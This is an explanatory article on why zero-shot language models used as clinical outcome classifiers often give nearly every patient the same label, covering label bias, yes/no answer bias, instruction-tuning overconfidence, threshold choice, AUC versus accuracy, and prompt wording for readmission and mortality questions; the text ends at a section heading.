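# Zero-shot large language models as clinical outcome classifiers: one-class predictions and how they distort reported metrics

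## What zero-shot clinical classification is and what one-class prediction looks like

Zero-shot clinical classification means using a general-purpose language model, such as GPT-4o or Llama, to sort patients by outcome from written instructions alone. The model receives a patient's record and a question, such as whether the patient will die in hospital, and its answer becomes the patient's label. Nobody trains the model on the task, and the prompt contains no examples of earlier patients with known outcomes. The method suits a hospital that can send records to a commercial model but cannot train its own. *Generalist Foundation Models Are Not Clinical Enough for Hospital Operations* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models with such hospitals in mind.

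Zero-shot clinical classification is part of the wider field of health-care text classification, the automatic sorting of notes, reports and messages into categories. *Large Language Models for Health Care Text Classification* (Sakai and Lam, 2026) reviewed 65 studies in this field and found that all of them used accuracy-related metrics. Such metrics can hide one-class prediction, also called degenerate prediction, in which the model gives all or nearly all patients the same label regardless of what is in their records. If the outcome is rare, a model that answers "no" for everyone will be right about most patients but will miss every patient who has the outcome.

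### From record to label

The record first has to become text. Clinical notes are already text, but laboratory values, diagnoses and drug codes need writing out, or "serialising", as a list or in a structured format such as JSON. In *Scaling Recurrence-aware Foundation Models for Clinical Records via Next-Visit Prediction* (2026), the model received each history as JSON, without the oldest entries if it was too long. In *Similar patients make language models predict death less often, not better* (2026), Zhan, Wang and colleagues used hospital discharge summaries and cut long ones to their first 2,000 and last 1,000 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). They kept the end because it usually covers the hospital course and where the patient went next.

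Shah-Mohammadi, Millar and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding uncertainty in large language model predictions of early death*, gave GPT-4o the notes from the first 24 hours of intensive care for patients with acute kidney failure. They asked whether the patient was at high risk of dying during the admission and required a one-word answer. They counted "Yes" as a prediction of death and "No" as a prediction of survival. *DeVisE* (2025) instead has the model answer 1 for death and 0 for survival, while *Scaling Recurrence-aware Foundation Models* has it answer Y or N and give a confidence score between 0 and 1.

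A researcher can take the answer word as it stands or look at the numbers behind it. A language model writes one token at a time, and before each one it computes a probability for every token that could come next. Zhan and colleagues asked Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to answer POSITIVE if the patient was likely to live more than 90 days after discharge and NEGATIVE otherwise. They wrote the opening words of the reply themselves, so that the answer followed almost at once, and turned the two probabilities into a score:

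score = P(NEGATIVE) / (P(NEGATIVE) + P(POSITIVE))

If NEGATIVE has a probability of 0.6 and POSITIVE 0.2, the score is 0.75. Scores of 0.5 or more counted as predictions of death. The wording is easy to misread because the answer NEGATIVE corresponds to the positive class. In statistics, the positive class is the outcome under study, even when that outcome is bad, such as death, readmission or the onset of a disease.

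The threshold is the score at or above which a patient gets the positive label, here 0.5. Predicted risks are calibrated when they match observed frequencies, so that about 30% of patients with a predicted risk of 30% go on to have the outcome. Zhan and colleagues warn that their scores, which run from 0 to 1 and look like probabilities, are not calibrated risks.

AUC, also written AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with the outcome gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, with ties counting half. Scores that carry no information give 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Only the order of the scores matters, so a model can rank patients well and still give them all the same label. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a model that estimates the risk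 that an ovarian tumour is malignant, with an AUC of 0.91. Dividing all its risks by 100 leaves the AUC at 0.91, but every woman then falls below any sensible threshold for advanced surgery.

### The other meaning of "zero-shot"

Some researchers use "zero-shot" for a different kind of system, trained from scratch on health records. *Zero-shot medical event prediction using a generative pretrained transformer* (Redekop, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a model trained on the coded histories of 2.4 million patients in the Los Angeles area. The model's vocabulary consists of codes for diagnoses, drugs, procedures and laboratory results, and it predicts the next code in a patient's timeline. "Zero-shot" here means that the model had no further training for a particular disease.

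Such a model can estimate risk by simulation. Stanford HAI's *Why 'Zero-Shot' Clinical Predictions Are Risky* (2026) gives the example of simulating 100 futures for one patient. If 60 of them contain a readmission, the model reports a risk of 60%. *Sequence Composition in EHR Foundation Model Pretraining* (2026) uses 20 simulations per patient, so the estimated risk moves in steps of about five percentage points. These simulators also have calibration problems, which are Stanford HAI's main criticism. But they don't answer questions in words, so their results provide little evidence about a general-purpose model that has to choose between "yes" and "no".

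### Predicting an outcome and finding a fact

"Does this patient have diabetes?" and "Will this patient be readmitted within 30 days?" make very similar prompts. The answer to the diabetes question is usually in the notes, and the model only has to find it. This is called extraction, and language models have become good at it. *"I Know Where to Look," But Does the LLM?* (2026) cites high accuracy on tasks from picking out medical concepts to identifying barriers to good care. Readmission is a future event, so the notes contain, at best, clues about whether it will happen.

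Jiang and colleagues trained their own language models on a mix of hospital notes and web text and tested them at intervals during training. Reading comprehension improved as the models processed more text, but zero-shot AUC on hospital outcomes stayed near or below chance, and general training in following instructions did not help. Among the finished models from other developers, the best, DeepSeek R1, had an AUC of only 0.60 to 0.71 on four of the five tasks, which included readmission and length of stay. On the fifth, death in hospital, its AUC was 0.94. Jiang and colleagues suspect that the signs of approaching death resemble descriptions in medical publications, which are common in language models' training data.

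Readmission scores are low for trained models as well as prompted ones. *Machine Learning Prediction of 90-Day Readmission and Mortality in General Internal Medicine* cites systematic reviews in which readmission models scored 0.60 to 0.70 regardless of the algorithm, since much of what brings people back to hospital is not in the data. In *MedJev* (2026), a zero-shot model and its trained competitors all scored between 0.65 and 0.69. Zhu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *ClinicRealm*, report a higher figure of 0.88 for 30-day readmission from discharge notes, on a test set of 200 patients. They count a death within 30 days of discharge as a readmission, which may have made the task easier.

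Studies do not always distinguish prediction from extraction, and the label "mortality prediction" can cover both. ClinicRealm does distinguish them. Its best model reached an AUC of 0.91 for death in hospital using notes written in the first 24 hours of a stay. The best result using discharge summaries, from a different set of records, was 0.98. But staff write discharge summaries after the outcome, and Zhu and colleagues regard the discharge-summary task as document classification rather than forecasting, even though they deleted words such as "expired" and "deceased".

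Zhan and colleagues' study is also a borderline case. Its summaries predate the deaths in question, but some record a discharge to hospice, and 149 of the 176 hospice records in the test set were followed by death within 90 days. Excluding the hospice records lowered the average AUC only from 0.858 to 0.840, so the model was evidently using more than the mention of hospice.

### One-class prediction in a cohort of 1,000 patients

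Suppose that 1,000 patients leave hospital and 100 of them have the outcome, say death within 90 days. A language model reads all the records and answers "yes" for five patients. Four of the five do die. A confusion matrix, which sets the model's labels against what happened, looks like this:

| | Outcome occurred | Outcome did not occur | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model answered "yes" | 4 true positives | 1 false positive | 5 |
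| Model answered "no" | 96 false negatives | 899 true negatives | 995 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The basic measures all come from these cells:

- Prevalence is the share of patients who have the outcome: 100 of 1,000, or 10%.
- The predicted-positive rate is the share of patients to whom the model gives the positive label: 5 of 1,000, or 0.5%.
- Recall, which medical papers usually call sensitivity, is the share of patients with the outcome whom the model labels positive: 4 of 100, or 4%.
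- Specificity is the share of patients without the outcome whom the model labels negative: 899 of 900, or 99.9%.
- Precision, or positive predictive value, is the share of positive labels that are correct: 4 of 5, or 80%.

The model misses 96 of the 100 deaths, yet a paper that led with its specificity and precision would make it look like a cautious and rather good classifier. The natural comparison is a constant baseline, a rule that gives every patient the same answer. Here that answer is "no", because survival is the majority class, the more common outcome in the data. Always answering "no" would reproduce 995 of the model's 1,000 labels. The model does have some ability to identify deaths, since four of the five patients it flagged died, while five patients picked at random would usually include at most one death. But it flags so few patients that this ability hardly shows in the labels.

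*Labeling Clinical Notes With Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Nazmifar and colleagues, 2026) reports figures like these. The study tested 46 models on whether each of 380 notes showed each of 29 conditions. One small model, Qwen 2 VL 2B, had a precision of 91% and a recall of 7.5%. This was an extraction task, so the evidence was in the notes.

### Two failures that look alike

A model trained on labelled patients can learn one-class prediction from the data, because training adjusts it to reduce its errors on those patients. If nine in ten had no event and the records only weakly indicate who did, "no event" is the safe guess, and it gets safer as the outcome gets rarer. *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models* points out that classifying everyone as low risk is 99% accurate when 1% of people have the event.

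Irakiza, Gashaija and colleagues (2026) provide a nearly pure case of one-class prediction in *Leveraging machine learning algorithms to assess the impact of cervical cancer*. They trained several models on Rwandan registry data in which 82.6% of the women were alive at last contact. Their logistic regression predicted survival for 742 of 743 test patients. It was right about 608 of the 609 survivors and wrong about all 134 women who died. Their preferred model, a gradient-boosting classifier, has a reported sensitivity of 99.7%, but the positive class is being alive, so this figure measures how many survivors it identified correctly. Its AUC in cross-validation was 0.55.

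A prompted model cannot have learned the safe guess this way. Its training text may have included the fact that most patients survive a hospital stay, but it has no information about how often the outcome occurs in the cohort at hand unless the prompt supplies it. When such a model gives nearly every patient the same label, the causes are in the model and the wording of the question. One cause is label bias, a tendency to favour one answer word regardless of the patient's record. The favoured label matches the majority class only by chance.

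*Classifying Cancer Stage with Open-Source Clinical Large Language Models* (2024) compares trained and prompted models on the task of telling from a report whether a cancer had spread to distant parts of the body. Few of the cancers had spread. Clinical-BigBird, which was trained on labelled reports, leaned towards the common class and found only 19% of the cancers that had spread. Med42-70B, a medical language model working from a prompt, found 70%, but it predicted spread far too often, and only 13% of its positive labels were correct.

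So the lean can be towards "yes", even when "yes" means death. In Zhan and colleagues' cohorts 16% of patients died within 90 days. With one wording of the zero-shot prompt, Qwen3-8B predicted death for 69% of them on average, and with another wording for 36%. The patients, the model and the threshold were the same both times. GPT-4o went further in the kidney-failure study. Shah-Mohammadi and colleagues had balanced their test set so that half the patients died, and the model labelled 93% of the deaths correctly but only 13% of the survivors. That works out at a "yes" for about nine patients in ten. (The prompt asked for a "yes" if the patient was "at risk" of death, which is true of most people in intensive care.)

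Other models lean towards "no". In *SUP-MIMIC*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had 13 language models check whether intensive-care patients currently had a given diagnosis, which is not a forecast. The models were 30 to 50 percentage points more accurate on patients without the disease than on patients with it. Llama 3.3 70B, for example, was right about 80% of the patients without the disease and 36% of those with it. Yu and colleagues observe that defaulting to "no" works well when each diagnosis is rare. Rare outcomes can also make a forecast look better than it is. In *Knowledge-Augmented Large Language Model for Multimodal Electronic Health Record–Based Risk Prediction*, where the readmission rate was 4%, language-model baselines including Claude 3.7 Sonnet found fewer than 30% of the readmitted patients, yet most models tested on the task had high accuracy.

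Mukherjee and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that the direction depends on the model, because they gave each model the same notes and the same question. Qwen 1.5 0.5B had a recall of 100% and a precision of 15.1%, exactly what a constant "yes" would score, since the conditions were present in 15.1% of all the note-and-condition pairs. Qwen 2 0.5B, a later model of the same size from the same family, had a recall of 0.8%. These are very small models and the task was extraction, so such extreme results may not be typical of forecasts by large models.

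The distinction matters when the model is used on different patients. Suppose the model moves from the 1,000-patient cohort to a hospice service where 900 of 1,000 patients die within 90 days, and it still finds 4% of the deaths. It then flags 36 of the patients who die and misses 864, so it mostly predicts "no" even though "no" is now the rare outcome. A model trained on that hospice's own records would probably have tended to predict death for everyone.

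## Why a prompted model gives nearly every patient the same label

A model can give every patient the same label even if it estimates each patient's risk correctly. Cruz, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2024) note in *Evaluating language models as risk scores* that choosing the more likely of two answers is the same as setting a threshold of 0.5. If the probability of "yes" equals the patient's true risk, the answer is "yes" only for patients whose risk is above 50%. Many cohorts contain hardly any such patients, so nearly everyone is labelled "no".

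### A calibrated model that always answers "no"

If 800 of 1,000 patients have a 2% risk of dying within 90 days and the other 200 have a 42% risk, about 100 will die, 16 from the larger group and 84 from the smaller one. A perfectly calibrated model gives the two groups scores of 0.02 and 0.42. Both are below 0.5, so it labels all 1,000 patients "no" and its recall is zero.

The scores themselves are good. There are 100 × 900 = 90,000 ways to pair a patient who dies with one who survives:

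- In 84 × 784 = 65,856 pairs, the patient who dies has the higher score.
- In 16 × 784 + 84 × 116 = 22,288 pairs, the scores are equal, and each pair counts half.
- In the other 16 × 116 = 1,856 pairs, the survivor has the higher score.

The AUC is therefore (65,856 + 11,144) / 90,000, or about 0.86. A threshold of 0.4 would flag the 200 high-risk patients and catch 84 of the 100 deaths. It would also lower accuracy from 90% to 86.8%, because 116 of the flagged patients survive. No rule based on these scores is more accurate than a threshold of 0.5, so anyone who judges the model by accuracy alone will prefer that threshold, even though it flags no patients.

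Calibration does not guarantee a good ranking either. As Cruz and colleagues point out, a model that gives everyone the average risk is calibrated by definition. In this cohort, it would score all 1,000 patients 0.10 and have an AUC of 0.5, yet it would assign the same labels as the better model.

All this follows from arithmetic, but how many real cases it explains is less clear, because the answer probabilities of prompted models are seldom calibrated. It cannot explain a model that predicts death far more often than patients die, as Qwen3-8B did. It fits better when a model estimates the overall risk realistically. *Large Language Models are Approximate Survival Estimators* (2026) reports that frontier models, without training on the task, gave realistic survival estimates for cancer patients but ranked individual patients less well than a trained statistical model did, in every cancer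 type and in both cohorts. Such a model could reasonably answer "no" for everyone if asked whether patients with a good prognosis will die this year.

### A constant that swamps the record

Label bias is easiest to see in log-odds. The log-odds of "yes" is the natural logarithm of P(yes) divided by P(no). It is zero when the two answers are equally likely, positive when "yes" is likelier and negative when "no" is. It can be written as a sum:

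log [P(yes) / P(no)] = s(record) + b(prompt, answer words)

Here s depends on what is in the patient's record, and b, the label bias, is the same for every patient as long as the model, the prompt and the answer words stay the same. The model answers "yes" when s + b is above zero, so if b is −3, only patients with s above 3 get a "yes".

Suppose the records of three patients contribute −1.5, 0.5 and 1.5. The table shows their probabilities of "yes" under three values of b:

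| Label bias b | Patient A (s = −1.5) | Patient B (s = 0.5) | Patient C (s = 1.5) | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18% | 62% | 82% | no, yes, yes |
| −3 | 1% | 8% | 18% | no, no, no |
| +3 | 82% | 97% | 99% | yes, yes, yes |

The patients keep the same order in every row, so the AUC does not change. The labels change completely.

Treating b as a constant is a simplification, since a model's bias towards "no" might be stronger when the record is long. But evidence suggests the simplification often works. *Calibrate Before Use* (Zhao, Wallace and colleagues, 2021) found that GPT-3's biases typically amounted to a simple shift in its output. With one prompt for judging whether film reviews were positive, the usual threshold of 0.5 produced many false positives, but raising it to 0.68 gave 94% accuracy.

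Lu, Zhang and Wang (2025), in *Systematic Bias in Large Language Models*, fitted a similar equation to the answers of five later models. Acting as survey respondents, the models judged 210 statements about values, sometimes on a scale from 0 to 10 and sometimes by choosing between support and opposition. The fitted constant for the two-way choice was about −1.0 in log-odds (95% interval −1.7 to −0.4), which would lower an even chance of support to 27%.

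### Where the constant comes from

Zhao and colleagues named three sources of the bias. Two of them arise only when the prompt contains worked examples. GPT-3 tended to predict the label that most of the examples had (majority label bias) and the label that came last (recency bias). Recency bias could outweigh majority label bias. When the prompt contained three positive reviews followed by one negative review, a small version of GPT-3 labelled nearly 90% of new reviews negative, although half were positive.

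The remaining source of bias they identified, common token bias, also affects prompts without examples. GPT-3 tended to output answer words that were frequent in its training text. When it sorted encyclopaedia entries into 14 equally common topics, it predicted "book" 11 times as often as "artist". Across the topics, a label's frequency on the web had a correlation of 0.67 with how often GPT-3 predicted it.

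Zhao and colleagues measured the bias by replacing the review with "N/A", which has no sentiment to classify. An unbiased model would give "positive" a probability of 50%, but with one prompt GPT-3 gave it 61.8%, which corresponds to a b of about 0.48 in the equation above. They called their correction "calibration", as in zeroing a scale, which differs from the statistical meaning of the word.

According to the survey *Calibration in Deep Learning* (2023), Fei and colleagues later refined the measurement by replacing "N/A" with random words from the task's own texts. Zheng and colleagues found that the letters marking multiple-choice options carry their own bias, so a model can favor "A" over "B" even when neither letter means anything.

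Recent models still show such biases. *Same Judgment, Different Yes* (Huang, Lu and Cai, 2026) tested eight models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6.1 sol, on questions about short moral stories in six languages. When the models chose between two written statements, they picked the second about 55% of the time on average. They also favoured whichever statement repeated the key term in the question.

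The biases that come from examples matter again when a hospital adds earlier patients to the prompt. When Zhan and colleagues added similar patients, Qwen3-8B predicted death less often. Majority label bias is one possible explanation, since most patients in these cohorts survived. AUC, which measures how well the model ranks patients by risk, was lower than with the zero-shot prompt in all nine cancers for which they report the comparison. The drop ranged from 0.025 to 0.081, and the 95% interval for the difference excluded zero in four of the nine.

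### The preference for "no"

The labels "yes" and "no" can themselves bias a model's answer. Lu and colleagues also had their five models judge the same 213 news headlines in three formats. On a rating scale, 39.9% of the judgments were positive. That figure fell to 23.2% when the models answered yes or no to whether a headline was positive, and rose to 59.3% when they were asked whether it was negative, so that "no" meant positive.

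The word "no" accounted for only part of the models' bias towards negative verdicts. When the answers were the letters K and L, and each letter meant "positive" half the time, the models still judged only 24.6% of headlines positive. So the forced choice between two answers also pushed them towards the negative verdict.

*Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) tested five models and found no general tendency to agree with whatever a question proposes, a known habit of human survey respondents. In English, replacing neutral A and B answers with "yes" and "no" increased the number of answers equivalent to "no" by 31% to 203%, depending on the model.

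Huang and colleagues found the same bias toward answering "no" in all 48 of their combinations of model and language when they asked plain yes-or-no questions. Models were less likely to judge an act wrong when asked "was it wrong?" than when asked "was it right?", by an average of about 22 percentage points.

The direction of the bias varies between models, however. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, tested ten frontier models in 23 configurations and separated preferences for an answer word from preferences for its position on the page and for the verdict itself. On a scale from −1 to 1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning had a preference of −0.70 towards the word "no" and a smaller one towards the option printed last. GPT-5.6 Luna, also without reasoning, had almost no preference between the words, but had a preference of 0.42 for the affirmative verdict,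 whatever label stood for it. Swapping "yes" and "no" to check for bias would therefore detect Sonnet 4.5's bias but miss Luna's.

The models' bias towards answering "no" most likely comes from chatbot training. *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making* compared models with and without this training and concluded that it was the probable cause. Human participants in the same study did not show the bias.

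Song, Yu and Yoon (2025), in *A Multifaceted Analysis of Negative Bias in Large Language Models*, found that models prefer "no" most strongly on questions where they lack the relevant knowledge. They tested what four models knew using questions from seven collections, including one drawn from medical abstracts. They then asked every question twice, once for a "yes" or "no" and once as a choice between two fuller answers. On questions where the models lacked the knowledge, they gave extra "no" answers to the yes-or-no version in 24 of 28 combinations of model and collection. The larger GPT-4o had a stronger bias than the small Mistral model, and having the models reason in writing first tended to make the bias worse.

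Song and colleagues also tried offering "unanswerable" as a third option. On questions that Qwen2.5-7B could not answer and whose correct answer was "yes", 94% of its "no" answers changed to "unanswerable", compared with 30% of its "yes" answers. For GPT-4o the figures were 62% and 34%. Some answers were bound to change because the questions were chosen as ones the models could not answer. But "no" answers changed more often than "yes" answers, which suggests that the models often answer "no" when they cannot determine the answer.

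That result is worrying for clinical forecasts, where the record rarely settles the answer. But the preference for "no" was measured on trivia, headlines and moral stories, not discharge summaries, so its contribution to one-class prediction in clinical data is an inference. Other influences can evidently outweigh it, since GPT-4o leaned heavily towards "yes" in the kidney-failure study.

### Overconfidence after instruction tuning

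Developers first train a base model to continue text, then train it further to follow requests and hold conversations, which is called instruction tuning. Hospitals normally use the tuned version, and its answer probabilities tend to be more extreme than the base model's.

Cruz and colleagues showed this with US census data. They had seventeen models predict from ten facts about a person whether that person earned more than $50,000 a year. The task resembles a clinical forecast because the facts do not determine the answer, so a good model should often be unsure. The base models' scores clustered around 0.5, while the tuned versions often gave scores near 0 or 1. Llama 3 70B had an AUC of 0.86 before and after tuning, but its confidence went from 0.07 below its accuracy to 0.22 above it. In a test of another model, Mixtral 8x7B, Cruz and colleagues provided only place of birth and race. The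 tuned version became less confident, as it should, but its scores were still far more spread out than the base version's.

Later studies also found that tuning worsens calibration. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared the base and tuned versions of six models on exam questions. Tuning raised accuracy by 3.7 percentage points but widened the average gap between confidence and accuracy by 13.1 points. Putting the question in chat format widened the gap by another 2.7 points. *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (2026) found worse calibration after tuning in every language tested.

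The effect has been measured, but its causes are less settled. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues describe two explanations proposed in earlier research. One is that the automatic graders used in training reward confident answers whether or not they are right. The other is that training on human preferences concentrates probability on a single answer, leaving less for other good ones. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) adds that most benchmarks score "I don't know" as zero, the same as a wrong answer, so guessing never lowers a model's score.

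Overconfidence alone does not change any labels. If tuning multiplies every patient's log-odds by four, the signs stay the same, so every patient keeps the same label. Only the probabilities become more extreme. With b at −3, patient C in the table above had an 18% probability of "yes". The multiplication lowers it to about 0.25%, so a moderate lean towards "no" looks like near-certainty that the patient will live.

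Google's Gemma 7B shows that a model's tendency to favor one answer is separate from its confidence in that answer. The tuned version confidently predicted a high income for everyone. Its AUC was 0.84, close to the best in the study, but its accuracy was only 0.37, the share of people with high incomes. Cruz and colleagues report this as a failure of the tuned model, but the base version's accuracy was also 0.37, so it was probably already giving the same answer with less confidence. By contrast, Llama 3 8B's accuracy rose from 0.38 before tuning to 0.62 after it.

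Base models are instead fragile because their scores vary little between patients. The standard deviation of Mixtral's base scores was between 0.02 and 0.06, so moving their average from 0.5 to 0.6 is enough to put nearly every patient on the same side of the threshold.

Extreme scores also make one-class predictions harder to correct, because patients whose scores all round to 0 or 1 can no longer be told apart. *TRIAGE* (Jang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) found that written reasoning pushes predictions of death in hospital even closer to 0 or 1.

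### "Healthy" or "high risk" by default

Medical explanations for one-class prediction are mostly conjecture. In SUP-MIMIC, the test of intensive-care diagnoses, the models were more confident when they answered that a disease was absent than when they answered that it was present. Yu and colleagues suggest that models give "conservative" answers when a diagnosis is uncertain. They did not test this against the simpler possibility that the models tend to answer "no" on any subject.

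*Phase-Based Dynamic Prediction of Delayed Cerebral Ischemia After Aneurysmal Subarachnoid Hemorrhage* reports the opposite tendency, toward higher-risk ratings. The study compared a language model with intensive-care specialists in predicting a loss of blood supply to the brain that can follow a brain haemorrhage. The model gave fewer "low risk" ratings than the specialists did, both to patients who went on to have this complication and to patients who never had it. The study attributes the result to a more cautious threshold, not to a better ability to tell the patients apart.

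"Caution" could explain why a model calls nearly every patient healthy or why it calls nearly every patient high-risk, so it doesn't predict which will happen. Safety training may make a model less likely to reassure people, or less likely to say they have a disease, but each hypothesis needs its own test. One useful check is to ask about survival as well as death. A model biased towards one prognosis should give opposite answers to the two questions, while a model biased towards the word "no" will answer "no" to both.

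*Aligning Probabilistic Beliefs under Informative Missingness* (Kobayashi, Jeanselme and Joshi, 2025) provides evidence that the instructions affect a model's predictions. Qwen3 models of four sizes estimated the risk of death for 500 coronary-care patients, with missing laboratory tests marked as "not measured". A vague instruction to consider what the missing tests might mean led the larger models to raise their estimates. The largest model's log-loss, a measure of prediction error that heavily penalises confident mistakes, rose from 0.57 to 0.64. It fell to 0.49 when the instruction explained the connection between missing tests and risk, for instance that doctors may omit a test because a patient is stable. The patients and their results were identical, so a fixed level of medical caution in the model cannot explain the changes.

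Another conjecture is that medical writing overstates risk. Textbooks and case reports focus on patients who deteriorate, and few people write up an alarming blood result that turned out to be harmless. A model trained on such text might link alarming findings to death too strongly. Consistent with this, when Kobayashi and colleagues added example patients to the prompt, the worst errors were mostly confident predictions of death for people who looked severely ill but survived. They attribute these errors to the models copying patterns from the examples and not accounting for how rare death was. Neither explanation has been tested directly. Testing the first would require training a model on a different mix of cases.

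### Weak signal or a misplaced threshold

In the label-bias equation, even a modest b can produce one-class predictions if s hardly varies. If the records contribute only between −0.2 and 0.2, a b of −0.5 gives every patient a probability of "yes" between 33% and 43%. The model therefore answers "no" for everyone, because b outweighs s in every case.

When s hardly varies, the record may contain little information about the outcome, as seems to be true of readmission, which even trained models predict poorly. Or the record may contain the information and the model may fail to use it. *GLoC-EHR* (2026) gives an example of this second problem. Zero-shot Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.3-70B predicted death, long stays and readmission far worse than every trained model did, and asking them to reason first lowered their AUC further. The best model trained separately for each task had an average AUC of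 0.879 across the three, so the records did contain useful information.

A misplaced threshold is a different problem from weak signal, and easier to fix. The scores rank patients well, but nearly all fall on one side of 0.5 because the outcome is rare or b is large. Moving the threshold corrects this. It doesn't help when the signal is weak, because the ranking is then meaningless and a new threshold just flags a different number of patients more or less at random.

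The labels cannot distinguish the two faults, but scores and known outcomes can. Suppose two models each answer "no" for all 1,000 patients in the earlier example. One has the calibrated scores and the other has random scores. Now flag the 200 patients with the highest scores from each:

| | AUC | Deaths among the 200 flagged | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated scores | 0.86 | 84 | 84% | 42% |
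| Random scores | 0.50 | about 20 | 20% | 10% |

With random scores, flagging a fifth of the patients finds a fifth of the deaths, and precision equals the prevalence. A practical test is therefore to calculate the AUC on a sample of patients whose outcomes are known. If it is clearly above 0.5, the threshold causes some of the failure. A new threshold will not help if the AUC is close to 0.5.

The spread of the scores is a poor substitute for this test. Tuned models can give extreme scores from almost no useful information, as Mixtral did with place of birth and race. A narrow spread can be just as misleading, since the calibrated model in the example gives only two different scores, both below 0.5, and still ranks patients well.

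SUP-MIMIC contains a fairly clear case of a misplaced threshold. GPT-4o's AUC was about 0.83, yet at a threshold of 0.5 it found only 52% of the patients who had the disease. Yu and colleagues then chose the threshold at which the error rates for sick and healthy patients were equal, which for their models lay between 0.43 and 0.48. GPT-4o's recall rose to 65%. Scores with an AUC of 0.83 would typically allow about 75% at that point, so the direction of the change is more convincing than its size.

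Many real cases will combine a misplaced threshold with a weak signal, as when a model labels every patient "no" and has an AUC of 0.65. A better threshold will then find some of the patients who have the outcome, but it will also produce many false alarms.

An AUC estimated from a small sample is unreliable. With 100 deaths and 900 survivors, a model with no predictive ability will usually have an AUC between 0.44 and 0.56. With 10 deaths and 90 survivors, the range is roughly 0.31 to 0.69, so researchers running a pilot study of 100 patients could easily mistake a useless model for one that only needs a new threshold.

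## Writing the prompt for a yes-or-no clinical outcome

A researcher who cannot retrain a model can still change its prompt, and a change of wording or input can alter most of the labels. A first attempt at predicting 30-day readmission might look like this:

> You are an experienced physician. Read the patient's record and decide whether the patient is at risk of readmission. Answer yes or no.
>
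> [the whole record, with laboratory results as bare numbers]

A better version would be:

> The text below describes an adult who has just left this hospital alive. It contains only what staff had recorded by the time of discharge.
>
> Which of these will happen in the 30 days after discharge?
>
> A. The patient will have an unplanned overnight admission to this hospital.
>
> B. The patient will not have an unplanned overnight admission to this hospital.
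>
> Each laboratory result has its unit and reference range. "Not measured" means that the record contains no result from this stay.
>
> [the discharge summary, then the laboratory results]
>
> Reply with one letter, A or B.

The researcher sends this prompt twice for each patient, swapping the meanings of A and B the second time, and records the answer and the probability of each letter. The probabilities matter because better wording does not remove the 50% threshold.

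The better version also drops the "experienced physician" line. *REACT-LLM* (2025) compared five prompting strategies, including role-playing, across six models and seven clinical outcomes, and none helped consistently. The line probably does little harm, but there is no good reason to expect it to help much.

### The outcome, the window and the moment of prediction

Every patient is at risk of readmission to some degree, so if the prompt asks about risk, "yes" is a defensible answer for all of them. The prompt should instead ask whether a specific event will happen, and define that event the way the test data record it. Many hospitals have data only on readmissions to their own wards, so if the prompt asks about "any hospital", a correct prediction of an admission elsewhere will count as an error. The prompt should also say whether planned admissions count, because a patient with a chemotherapy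 appointment next week is almost certain to come back.

Researchers also need to decide how to classify deaths. A patient who dies at home on day five without being readmitted belongs under B in the prompt above. A researcher could instead exclude such patients or count their deaths as readmissions, as the ClinicRealm study did. Any of these choices can be reasonable, provided that the prompt and the labels agree.

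The moment of prediction determines what the model may read. Zhan and colleagues set it at the time the patient left hospital or the time the discharge summary became available, whichever was later. They excluded patients who had died by that date and counted deaths from day 1 to day 90 after it. Without a rule like this, a summary finished a week after discharge could mention the readmission that the model is supposed to predict.

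Stating the time window in the prompt does not ensure that the model uses it. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Prompting Large Language Models for Zero-Shot Clinical Prediction*, asked GPT-4 about death by the time of discharge, within one month of discharge and within six months. The predictions had much the same distribution each time, although the true risk can only grow as the window lengthens. GPT-4 is now an old model, but it is easy to repeat the check on a newer one by asking about readmission within 30 days and then within a year, and seeing whether the model predicts more readmissions for the year.

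Asking about one outcome at a time is also safer. When Zhu and colleagues asked about death and readmission together, the AUC fell from 0.74 to 0.72 for death and from 0.69 to 0.64 for readmission. The study had only 247 patients, so these drops are suggestive at best.

### The answers and their order

The prompt should explain what each answer means, because "positive" could otherwise refer to a good or a bad outcome. Zhan and colleagues tried two zero-shot wordings, only one of which explained what POSITIVE and NEGATIVE meant. That wording led to fewer predictions of death, higher accuracy (75.1% against 46.9%) and a higher mean AUC (0.858 against 0.828). It also described the model's role differently, so the explanation may not account for all of the improvement.

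"Yes" and "no" are clear labels, but *RBCorr* (2026) found a moderate bias towards "No" in every model it tested on yes-or-no questions. Larger and instruction-tuned models were usually less biased. Negative questions are worse because they make the bias harder to predict. When Huang and colleagues rephrased their questions in the style of "wasn't it wrong?", the direction of the bias reversed in 19 of 48 combinations of model and language.

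*Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* used a neutral form that named both possibilities, asking whether a contract clause was "valid" or "void" instead of whether it was valid. The readmission prompt also names both outcomes, each in a full statement. The answer letters can introduce another bias, but averaging the results from both letter assignments can cancel it. Suppose a model's log-odds of readmission are s + v + c when A means "readmitted", where s comes from the record, v is a preference for one prognosis, and c is a preference for the letter A or the option printed first. Exchanging the letters changes the log-odds to s + v − c, so the average of the two is s + v.

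If s + v is −1 and c is 0.8, for example, the two prompts give the same patient a 45% and a 14% chance of readmission. Averaging the log-odds gives 27%. Averaging does not remove the preference v, because a model that tends to predict readmission will do so whichever letter stands for it.

The order of the answer options often has a small effect on average. In *TrialJev* (2026), where models judged whether patients were eligible for clinical trials, swapping the options lowered the zero-shot models' accuracy by 1.35 to 3.05 percentage points and left 94% to 97% of predictions unchanged. A researcher who can see only the labels should still run both orders to find the patients whose labels depend on the order.

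### Whether to state the prevalence or the costs of errors

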